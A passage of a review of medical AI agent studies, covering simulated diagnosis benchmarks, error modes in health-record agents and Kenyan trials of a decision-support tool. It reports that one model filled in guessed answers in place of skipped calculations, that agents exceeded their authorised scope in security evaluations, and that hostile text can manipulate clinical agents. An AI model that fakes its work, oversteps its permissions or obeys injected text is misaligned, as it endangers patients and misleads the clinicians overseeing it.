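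The guideline scores count treatment only when the agent's diagnosis was correct. This usefully separates treatment skill from diagnostic skill, but it leaves out the roughly 64 of 574 patients the agent misdiagnosed, whom an agent acting alone would also treat.

A board-certified physician reviewed the safety of MIRA's prescribing for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts, doses unsuitable for patients with kidney damage, or unsafe opioid prescriptions. This is encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If one patient in fifty received a dangerous prescription, a sample of this size would include no such patient about a third of the time.

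The same review covered 468 prescriptions, including medicines patients already took at home. Eleven had the wrong numerical dose and fifteen had the wrong route (by mouth or into a vein, for example), so the dose was right in about 98% of prescriptions and the route in about 97%. But each patient had eight prescriptions on average, so if the eleven wrong doses fell on different patients, about one patient in five had a wrong dose.

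The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes some of the lapses. MIRA prescribed the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice for one patient. Four patients with lung clots received antibiotics that turned out to be unnecessary, although their symptoms made an infection plausible. For one patient with a lung clot, MIRA correctly started two blood thinners together but did not record that one should stop after five to seven days. A ward doctor who reads the chart the next morning would probably add the missing stop date, but if nobody reads it, the patient could stay on both drugs and risk bleeding.

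MIRA's largest lead over the board-certified physicians was in recording patients' home medicines, a clerical task. It recorded 95.2% of them, while the physicians recorded 12.5%, even when they were given full credit for writing "continue home medications". Emergency doctors often leave the full list for later or for a colleague, so Ferber and colleagues do not treat this gap as proof that MIRA provides better care. They think an agent could draft the list for a clinician to approve.

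The main test included only patients the hospital had admitted, so it could not show whether MIRA would admit people needlessly. To test this, the researchers wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and lung clots and let a modified MIRA send patients home. It never sent home anyone who needed to be admitted. Of the patients who could safely have gone home, it admitted 6 of the 20 with lung clots and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia.

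In a last experiment, Ferber and colleagues altered the simulated patients, for example by having them speak only German or insist that they were healthy. Average accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10.0 percentage points, with the biggest drop when they changed the patient's sex. They call the performance stable because no drop remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. That reading is generous, because they tested each alteration on only 80 patients, few enough that they could miss a real effect, and a ten-point drop would eliminate MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians.

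### HealthAgentBench

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on 75 tasks with raw healthcare data. The agents run commands in a terminal, where they can open images, query databases and write their own programs. In the June 2026 release, the best agent was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, with a success rate of about 42%. An October revision tested six newer agents. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 57.3%, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with 50.7% each, and Claude Opus 5 came last with 32.0%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the top score has a margin of error of about eleven percentage points in either direction.

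A task counts as a pass or a fail, with no credit for a partly correct answer.

| Category | What the agent must do to pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Correct a faulty draft so that no significant error remains | 6 of 10 |
| Chest CT scans | Get every requested finding right | 3 of 10 |
| Knee MRI scans | Answer all six questions correctly | 2 of 10 |
| Tumour areas on tissue slides | Mark the tumour with a score of at least 0.90 out of 1 | 9 of 10 |
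| Choice of tumour slides | Pick exactly the right set | 6 of 10 |
| Record auditing | Find every group of planted errors without too many false alarms | 4 of 8 |
| Calculations from records | Answer every question within tolerance | 6 of 6 |
| Predicting new diagnoses | Match or beat a reference model | 6 of 6 |
| Predicting cancer survival | Beat two reference models on three measures | 5 of 5 |

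No single agent achieved all of these results. Choosing the best agent for each category after the fact would still give only 47 passes out of 75.

In the X-ray tasks, the agent receives a draft report attributed to a junior radiologist. Liu and colleagues planted errors in it, for example by moving a finding from the left lung to the right or changing "worse" to "better". The agent must check the draft against the images and the patient's earlier films, and correct it without adding findings. A language model then compares the corrected draft with a radiologist-verified report five times, and the agent passes if at least three comparisons find no clinically significant error. In record auditing, the agent must search more than 800,000 rows of data without knowing which kinds of error to look for.

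All-or-nothing scoring can give a fairly accurate agent a very low score. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41 of 51 calculation questions correctly, but it passed none of the five batches they came in because it made at least one mistake in each. Similarly, an agent that answered each of the six knee MRI questions correctly 80% of the time would get all six right in only about a quarter of cases, if its errors were independent.

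The pass rate is a better guide to whether agents should act alone than to whether they should be used for advice. A radiologist who will read the report anyway can still benefit from a draft with four of its five errors removed. If the report goes straight into the record, the remaining error can still lead to the wrong treatment.

In the calculation tasks, Claude Opus 5 also took a shortcut when it received all 51 questions at once. It skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples, and its score fell from 48 to 27. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the work among four copies of itself and answered all 51 correctly. A doctor would notice a missing kidney-function value but could not tell a made-up one from a calculated one by looking at it.

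### Why both results can hold

When MIRA orders a CT scan, it receives the report that a radiologist wrote about the real patient. An agent in HealthAgentBench receives the scan itself, a stack of several hundred images, and has to find the abnormality. The best agents found it in 3 of 10 cases, and often disagreed with the reference labels even after looking at the right region. MIRA's 88.9% thus depends on human experts having already interpreted the scans, which is the part of the work that current agents do worst.

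MIRA also needed only one correct diagnosis per patient to score, whereas many HealthAgentBench tasks require a series of correct answers. Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA with doctors, but Liu and colleagues scored agents against reference labels and statistical models. Their 57.3% result therefore does not show that doctors would do better, and few doctors would find every planted error in 800,000 rows.

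HealthAgentBench shows that a hospital should not assume an agent that does well with written reports can also read the images. It offers no evidence about prescribing, because it has no patients to question and no treatments to choose.

### Repeated attempts and longer work

A clinic that lets an agent act alone needs it to succeed every time it handles the same kind of case, but tests that run each case once cannot measure this consistency.

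MedAgentBench, which a Stanford team published in 2025, places agents in a virtual health record and asks them to retrieve data and place orders. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, team member Kameron Black reports "a surprising amount of improvement" with newer models and expects agents to be ready for basic clinical housekeeping sooner than he had thought. However, GPT-5.5, which leads the HealthRex leaderboard for a later benchmark of the same type, completes only 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt. Over three attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on 28.0% of the tasks, sometimes on about 29% and never on about 43%.

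A hospital can hand over tasks that an agent always completes and withhold those it never completes. Tasks in the middle group, which the agent completes only some of the time, are harder to decide on because they may go well in a short pilot and fail later.

Longer work lowers success rates further. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on administrative jobs with dense rules, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment. The best of 30 combinations of model and software, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of tasks, and none completed more than 20% of tasks in all three attempts. When agents did all the tasks in one session, the success rate dropped to 3.8%. Though administrative, these jobs involve the same long chains of record searches, rules and irreversible steps as medical decisions.

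### AMIE and care over several visits

Nature published a second agent study alongside MIRA. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that Google compared its system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each spread over several visits. Actors played the patients over text chat. One part of AMIE talks to the patient while a slower part checks the case against British guidelines in the background. Reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for the physicians.

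AMIE is an adviser in this study, proposing tests and treatments without entering orders in a health record. The format may also explain part of its advantage. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said that many of the gains in the two Nature studies came from the "precision and completeness of plans" rather than clear differences in clinical correctness. A language model can write out every follow-up step in seconds, while a doctor typing to an actor may leave out steps that seem obvious. On a separate test of drug knowledge, AMIE beat the physicians on the harder questions, but even on the easier ones the best score was below 75%. Google's researchers say the system is "not ready for real-world translation".

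### Old models

Newer models had already surpassed those used in both Nature studies by the time the papers were published. AMIE runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to The Decoder, when Google's researchers moved AMIE's two-part design to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, it performed almost no better than the plain model. The newer model apparently had most of the structure and discipline that the design had added to the older one.

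Ferber and colleagues report no such comparison for MIRA. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's framework to models that run on local computers. It studies diagnostic reasoning and how agents signal confidence, but leaves out the links to a hospital record. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview on emergency-department cases for *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in Science. The model's age also limits what one can conclude from their results. They tested how well it reasons about a case and did not require it to carry out the resulting orders.

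Old results can mislead in either direction. In 2024, Hager and colleagues tested several language models on cases from the database that MIRA later used, and concluded that the models were too unreliable to manage complex patients alone. Two years later, MIRA did well on similar cases. HealthAgentBench gives a more direct comparison because it tested two models on identical tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 32.0% of them, and its successor passed 57.3%. MIRA would probably perform better with a current model, but its results would still come from a simulation with the same gaps.

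### What the simulations leave out

MIRA's simulated patients reported their symptoms unusually well. Their histories came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis and which tend to record the symptoms that turned out to matter. When the researchers asked the same question in different words, the answers agreed 99.4% of the time. They also checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early. The test is therefore fair and repeatable, but real patients are rarely so consistent.

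The choice of cases also favoured clear presentations. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose diagnosis on admission from the emergency department corresponded to their discharge diagnosis. They wanted to exclude patients whose illness became apparent only later, which is reasonable when the agent sees only the first day's results. But the rule also excludes patients whom the emergency doctors at first misdiagnosed, for whom a second opinion is most valuable.

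The same rule also affects the comparison with doctors, because it means the physicians who treated these patients in Boston had reached a matching diagnosis in every case. The four German doctors scored 78.1% while using a text chat, an unfamiliar interface and written findings from patients they could not see or touch. That score is a fair baseline for MIRA under those conditions, but it does not show that emergency physicians miss a fifth of such diagnoses.

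The record contained results only for tests that the Boston team had ordered. If MIRA or a doctor requested any other test, the answer was "N/A", so the agent could neither benefit from an unusual but useful test nor be misled by a false alarm from an unnecessary one. All laboratory values also dated from around the time of the patient's arrival, so the agent never had to decide whether a potassium result from eight months ago was recent enough to use.

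MIMIC-IV cases might also have been in the models' training data, since researchers can get access to the dataset by registering. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot exclude it, and they suggest reading their results as a possible upper bound.

Above all, nothing happens to MIRA's patients after admission, so the agent never has to respond to a failed antibiotic or a bleed caused by a blood thinner, or notice that its first idea was wrong. AMIE's repeated visits partly fill this gap. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) goes further by using a real-time medical simulation. The agent had to interpret text, sound and images during treatment, and it succeeded in stabilising patients. The study compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with an expert emergency physician. The many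 student attempts give a solid picture of how students perform, but they cover only four acute scenarios, far too few to show how the agent would handle the range of patients who arrive in a single night.

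## What can go wrong when an agent acts instead of advising?

An agent that acts makes the same kinds of mistakes as one that advises, but its mistakes can reach the patient as a wrong prescription, a cancelled test or a referral that was never sent. Errors can occur at any stage, from the first record search to the decision not to call a doctor. In principle, requiring a person to approve actions in advance could prevent many of these failures, but some involve no action to approve.

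*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), the health-record benchmark behind the HealthRex leaderboard, helps show where agents fail. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark divides the tasks into 670 checkpoints, such as finding a key result or placing a suitable order. Across twelve models, 12% of the failed checkpoints involved finding data, 50% reasoning about it, 19% carrying out actions and 18% writing notes. These shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contained.

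### Missing and outdated data

To renew a lisinopril prescription, an agent has to find the patient's latest potassium result, and that search can go wrong without any sign of trouble. *ART* (2026), an analysis of agents' errors on MedAgentBench, describes agents that mistook an older value for the latest because they did not ask for results in date order. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that a badly formed search can also return nothing, without an error message. An empty allergy list then looks the same whether the patient has no allergies or the search failed.

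Outdated facts can cause more errors than invented ones. *MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of giving a model access to a long medical history, using 188 multiple-choice questions and the records of 91 patients, which covered almost six years on average. Depending on the system, outdated information caused between 41% and 80% of the errors, while fabrication caused at most 12%.

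In one case, three systems gave 102.8 seconds as a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. That result was from earlier in the same hospital stay, and the most recent one was 38.6 seconds. If the patient were on heparin, a blood thinner, an agent acting on the old value might cut the dose even though the blood was already clotting at close to normal speed. Chan and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models may make fewer such errors.

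A doctor who must approve the change could catch an outdated value if the draft shows the value's date. Without the date, a quick look at the record might reassure the doctor, because 102.8 does appear there. Missing data is harder to catch because the doctor would have to run a separate search or already know the patient.

### Wrong inferences

An agent can also find the right records and misread them. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over health records, GPT-5.4 failed 20.2% of clean requests without any tool error. The figure rose to 42.4% with noisy requests. In typical failures, agents miscounted procedures, lost track of the order of events or used the wrong hospital stay.

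*ClinLens* (2026) tests agents on analysing clinical data rather than on treating patients. The agents' most common first failure, by far, was choosing the wrong episode of care. They identified the right patient in 89.0% of 1,010 runs, but identified both the right patient and the right episode in only 5.8%. No run passed every check up to and including the analysis. In some runs the agent still reached the correct final answer by an invalid route, so a hospital that scores only final answers would overestimate how well the agent works.

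Leading models rarely reach a plainly wrong conclusion. When Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they mostly found reasoning that was nearly right but lacked a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also found simple contradictions of the record. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking an acid-reducing drug, although the record listed one, pantoprazole.

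Requiring a doctor's approval before the agent acts works well against this kind of failure when the agent states its conclusion and the evidence for it, because the doctor can disagree with either. It works less well when the agent confuses one hospital stay with another, because every fact in the draft may be true of the patient, but at a different time.

### Dangerous omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on omissions. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 real requests for specialist advice, ten from each of ten specialties. It lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a scan, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three doctors rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm could result from wrongly taking or omitting it. Language models then wrote advice on the same cases, and the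 researchers compared it with the ratings.

The first version tested 31 models. The worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of severe errors.

A 2026 revision of the study by Wu and colleagues covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. Its 1,100 tasks are the original cases and ten variants of each. Depending on the system, the answers risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better than the general models. A control that did nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice.

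The best systems seem to have improved. In the first version, the safest model risked severe harm in about 9% of cases, compared with about 29% for the control that recommended only reassurance. The revised test penalizes inaction more heavily, yet the lowest rate fell to 2.9%. The prompts and grading also changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Part of the imbalance between omissions and harmful actions comes from the test itself. In the first version, a control that chose options at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Some severe errors are still harmful actions. One NOHARM patient with advanced melanoma had turned blue and developed unstable blood pressure in reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly, after other drugs to dampen the reaction.

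Recommending more of everything would not solve the problem. In the first version, models were safest at a moderate level of restraint and less safe when they recommended very little or very much. A model's average score can also hide where it leaves things out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergencies that require quick treatment, but 4 in one harm-reduction scenario where four of the five other models scored 1. Many of these scores are based on a single answer each.

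NOHARM does not measure how many patients are harmed. Its cases are puzzling outpatient questions, mostly non-urgent, and specialists at academic hospitals did most of the rating. Doctors also leave things out. In the first version, ten internists worked on 30 of the cases without AI help, and the best model scored 9.7 points higher than they did on a severity-weighted measure of safety.

Wu and colleagues concede that their grading software is strict and often counts an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. That may be unfair to a system that only advises, because a doctor who asked about a drug reaction will probably arrange the follow-up anyway. It is fairer for an agent that acts alone, since nobody will carry out a step the agent only implied.

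Prior approval also helps least with omissions. For example, the doctor may see that the agent wants to prescribe the right antibiotic, but nothing on the screen shows that it left out the follow-up blood test. To notice, the doctor would have to think through the case from the beginning or compare the draft with a checklist for the condition.

### Wrong orders and missing orders

An agent can make the right decision and still fail to carry it out. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at this stage on PhysicianBench, the most common problem was that the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. The next clinician could read that the patient is having a potassium test and wait for the result, even though no test was ordered.

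Action failures made up 14% to 21% of the total for all twelve models, strong or weak. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of turning a decision into a correct order is largely independent of a model's general ability. The same problem appears outside medicine. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tests agents on everyday tools such as calendars and email, and reports missing, incomplete or misdirected changes in 95.4% of failed runs, although most of those runs also had other faults.

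A wrong order is probably the easiest failure for prior approval to catch, because the doctor sees the drug, dose and patient's name. Prior approval can't catch an order the agent failed to place, because the doctor has nothing to review. Ordinary software could find the missing order by comparing the agent's note with the orders it placed.

### Errors kept in memory

After finishing a case, an agent may store a summary for later use. If it misread the date of the potassium test, it might save "potassium up to date" and treat that as fact at the next renewal. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of general-purpose models, traces how wrong answers enter memory, persist and re-emerge in later conversations. *MSM-Mem* (2026), which presents a memory system for medical agents, warns that a single wrong entry could amplify later errors over a long period.

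*MedGraph* (2026), an analysis of errors in five memory systems, notes that an agent can also mistake another person's medical information for the patient's own. If a patient mentions her mother's penicillin allergy and the agent records it as hers, she might miss out on the best antibiotic for years. The opposite error, losing the record of a patient's own allergy, is more dangerous.

If an agent stores a false entry and bases a prescription on it, a doctor who rejects the prescription protects the patient that day, but the entry remains and can cause the same mistake next month. To prevent that, the clinic could require clinicians to approve what the agent stores as well as what it does, or make the agent check the original record every time.

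### Failure to escalate

Escalation to a doctor should catch all of these failures, but it often depends on the same judgement that has just gone wrong. If an agent treats a clotting time of 102.8 seconds as current, or takes an empty search to mean no allergies, it has no reason to call a doctor. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that agents that choose tests and run several steps in sequence increase the need for limited permissions, error recovery and human escalation. Fan and colleagues found that researchers assess error recovery and clinician oversight less consistently than accuracy.

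NOHARM gives indirect evidence about failure to escalate, because the options an agent can omit include referrals and urgent evaluation in an emergency department. In the first version of the study, the best models led mainly because they omitted fewer tests and follow-up steps.

Fixed rules, such as the six-month limit on potassium results, avoid part of the problem because they apply however confident the agent is. But they only cover dangers somebody has foreseen, and they rely on correct dates. If the clinic makes the rules too broad, doctors receive so many cases that they stop reading them closely.

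If a clinician must approve every action an agent proposes, the agent does not need to recognise its own limits, but this helps only when it proposes something. If the agent reads a worrying message from a patient and decides that no action is necessary, that decision is not sent to a clinician for approval.

### How errors accumulate

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step is right with probability *p*, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without error, the agent would have to average no more than one mistake in about 2,000 steps.

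Real errors are not independent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. In PhysicianBench, Liu and Mohiuddin's team found that most of the documentation failures they examined followed from mistakes earlier in the task. An agent that reads the record of the wrong hospital stay will probably also misjudge the treatment and write a misleading note.

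When an agent's errors cluster, they affect fewer patients but leave each of those patients worse off. An agent that takes 20 steps per patient, with a 1% error rate per step, makes about 20 errors across 100 patients. If the errors are independent, about 18 patients have at least one, whereas if they come in groups of four, five patients have four each.

Errors also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of its attempts on PhysicianBench. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 10% of tasks and in at least one of three on about 85%. The actual figures were 28.0% and 57.4%. Because it tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks, asking it to try again helps much less than those assumptions would predict.

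NOHARM has the same pattern. Wu and colleagues measured how similar a model's results were across variants of one case, on a scale from 0 (no more alike than results from different cases) to 1 (identical). The values were between 0.5 and 0.85, so a patient who gets bad advice from a model would probably get bad advice again after describing the problem differently.

Checks can change these figures a great deal. If a check finds and fixes a share *c* of the errors at each step, the chance of a clean result becomes

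[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

With *p* at 99% and *c* at 80%, the chance of finishing 20 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 82% to 96%. A single check at the end that corrected 80% of the faulty cases would have almost the same effect. But a check at step 20 comes too late if the agent sent the prescription at step 7, so the best place for a check is immediately before an irreversible action.

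Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes within a run, and *EHR-RobustGym* still counts those mistakes as errors. An agent that opens the wrong note and then finds the right one has made an error by this count, but the patient comes to no harm. A search is easy to repeat, but correcting a wrong prescription after the pharmacy has handed over the tablets requires someone to reach the patient.

### One fault, many patients

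In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables several things that should fail independently. Identical agents can fail this way. For example, if a software update breaks their date sorting, the fault affects every patient from then on.

Outdated medical knowledge can have the same effect. In one constructed example from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), a patient has advanced urinary tract cancer that has progressed despite chemotherapy and immunotherapy. A model trained on superseded guidelines could recommend a toxic treatment and support it with evidence that was valid when those guidelines were current. It would probably make the same recommendation for other patients in the same situation, and a doctor who looked up the evidence would find that it was real.

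A shared cause can also disable the safeguards. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, applies the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of defence has holes and harm occurs when they line up. A second copy of the same AI model is a poor extra layer because it has the same weaknesses. When Wu and colleagues had one model revise another's advice, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model revised its own. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models.

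A human reviewer can make the same mistake as the agent. If the doctor reads only the agent's summary, and the summary contains the old potassium result, both are relying on the same failed search. Prior approval could stop the error for each patient if the doctor has another source of information. But five doctors might each reject one strange renewal without learning about the other four, so the clinic also has to collect the rejections and look for common reasons.

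### Conflicts between agents

Some designs divide a patient's care among several agents, such as one for the heart and one for the kidneys. Suppose the patient on lisinopril has heart failure and a rising potassium level. The heart agent renews the drug because it protects the heart, and the kidney agent stops it because of the potassium. Each decision is defensible, but the patient receives contradictory instructions. Both agents might also add a drug that raises potassium, each without information about what the other has done.

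Chan and colleagues name conflicting specialist recommendations as a risk of such designs, and they measured a related problem. They gave each specialist agent a part of the patient's history that was either separate from the other agents' parts or overlapped with them. When all specialists were active and a coordinator combined their answers, accuracy was 76.6% with separate histories and 91.5% with overlapping ones. Nearly all of the difference came from questions about finding facts and following them over time. Both designs scored 93.3% on questions that required several specialties. The agents answered exam questions rather than placing orders, so the study does not show how often they would give a real patient conflicting treatment.

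A single doctor approving both proposals would immediately see that they conflict. But if the heart agent's draft goes to a cardiologist and the kidney agent's goes to a nephrologist, each could approve an order that is sensible on its own, and the patient would still get both conflicting orders.

### Manipulation and actions beyond an agent's scope

Agents can fail by accident, but someone can also cause a failure deliberately. Hostile text can misdirect the language models that read it, including medical ones. Qi and colleagues point out that the consequences grow with the agent's powers, because a chatbot may produce misleading text, whereas an agent with tools may disclose private data or take an irreversible action. A clinical agent reads a great deal of text from outside its clinic, including patients' messages and letters from other hospitals.

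Prior approval by a doctor could stop a plainly strange order that results from manipulation. It protects less against an order that looks reasonable, especially if the evidence shown to the doctor contains the same false text. It does not prevent data leaks if the agent can read and send information without approval.

An agent may also exceed its authority without being attacked. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that some of their most capable agents had gone beyond their authorised scope during security evaluations. Those incidents did not involve clinical agents, but they matter for any hospital that relies on instructions to keep an agent within bounds. A model may not follow an instruction to wait for a doctor's signature, so the ordering software has to enforce that requirement, and the agent must not have the access rights to change the setting or sign for the doctor.

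## Has AI decision support improved care in live clinics?

Decision support has often worked less well in hospitals than its developers expected. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues independently tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave no alert for two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, has since revised the model so that hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Hand-written rules fared little better. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Language models can check free-text notes about almost any condition, and the most thorough tests of whether this helps patients come from Kenya.

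### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built reminders for some common conditions into its electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reminders, together with other quality improvement work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the reminders were too narrow for the variety of patients an officer sees in a day.

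AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. In the first version, officers had to press a button to get advice. Since January 2025 the check has run in the background each time an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. The response takes one of three forms:

- **Green:** a tick appears, meaning the model found no concerns.
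- **Yellow:** a bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red:** a pop-up describes a serious concern, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

The officer can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert. AI Consult cannot prescribe or order anything, so its autonomy is limited to giving advice.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which AI decision support helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a congenital heart defect.

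Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was often too late because the officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

### The 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

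Installing the software was not enough to get these results. At first, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed enthusiastic officers as coaches, tracked how often each officer left alerts unresolved, and told officers how they ranked. Their share fell to 20%, while the share for officers who could not see the alerts stayed at about 40%. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

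Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients who had seen an officer with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it harder for those interests to affect the result, but when two physicians read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than would be expected by chance.

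### The 2026 randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a more independent team began the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

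The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed the results of 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from an independent panel then judged each reported event.

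Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial that could detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few changes to primary care have an effect that large. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

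The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths), and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. The paper calls the tool safe in its abstract, but its discussion warns against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw counts show slightly more treatment failures with AI Consult, while the adjusted result shows fewer. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The press release from the researchers' university, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (University of Birmingham), gave the raw rates of 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

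Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it may have arisen because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. This happened because the trial randomised clinical officers instead of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool.

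An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the group with the tool still has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Differences between officers can distort the totals in the same way, for example if an officer with many difficult cases happens to be in the group with the tool.

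The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinic. However, it depends on a statistical model, and the paper does not report the failure rates by clinic that readers would need to check this explanation. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figure shows that the tool prevented treatment failure.

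### Why better plans need not mean healthier patients

The notes did improve. When the panel rated 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis as officers without it, and the increase was similar for appropriate treatment plans. Better notes might not reduce treatment failure, for several reasons.

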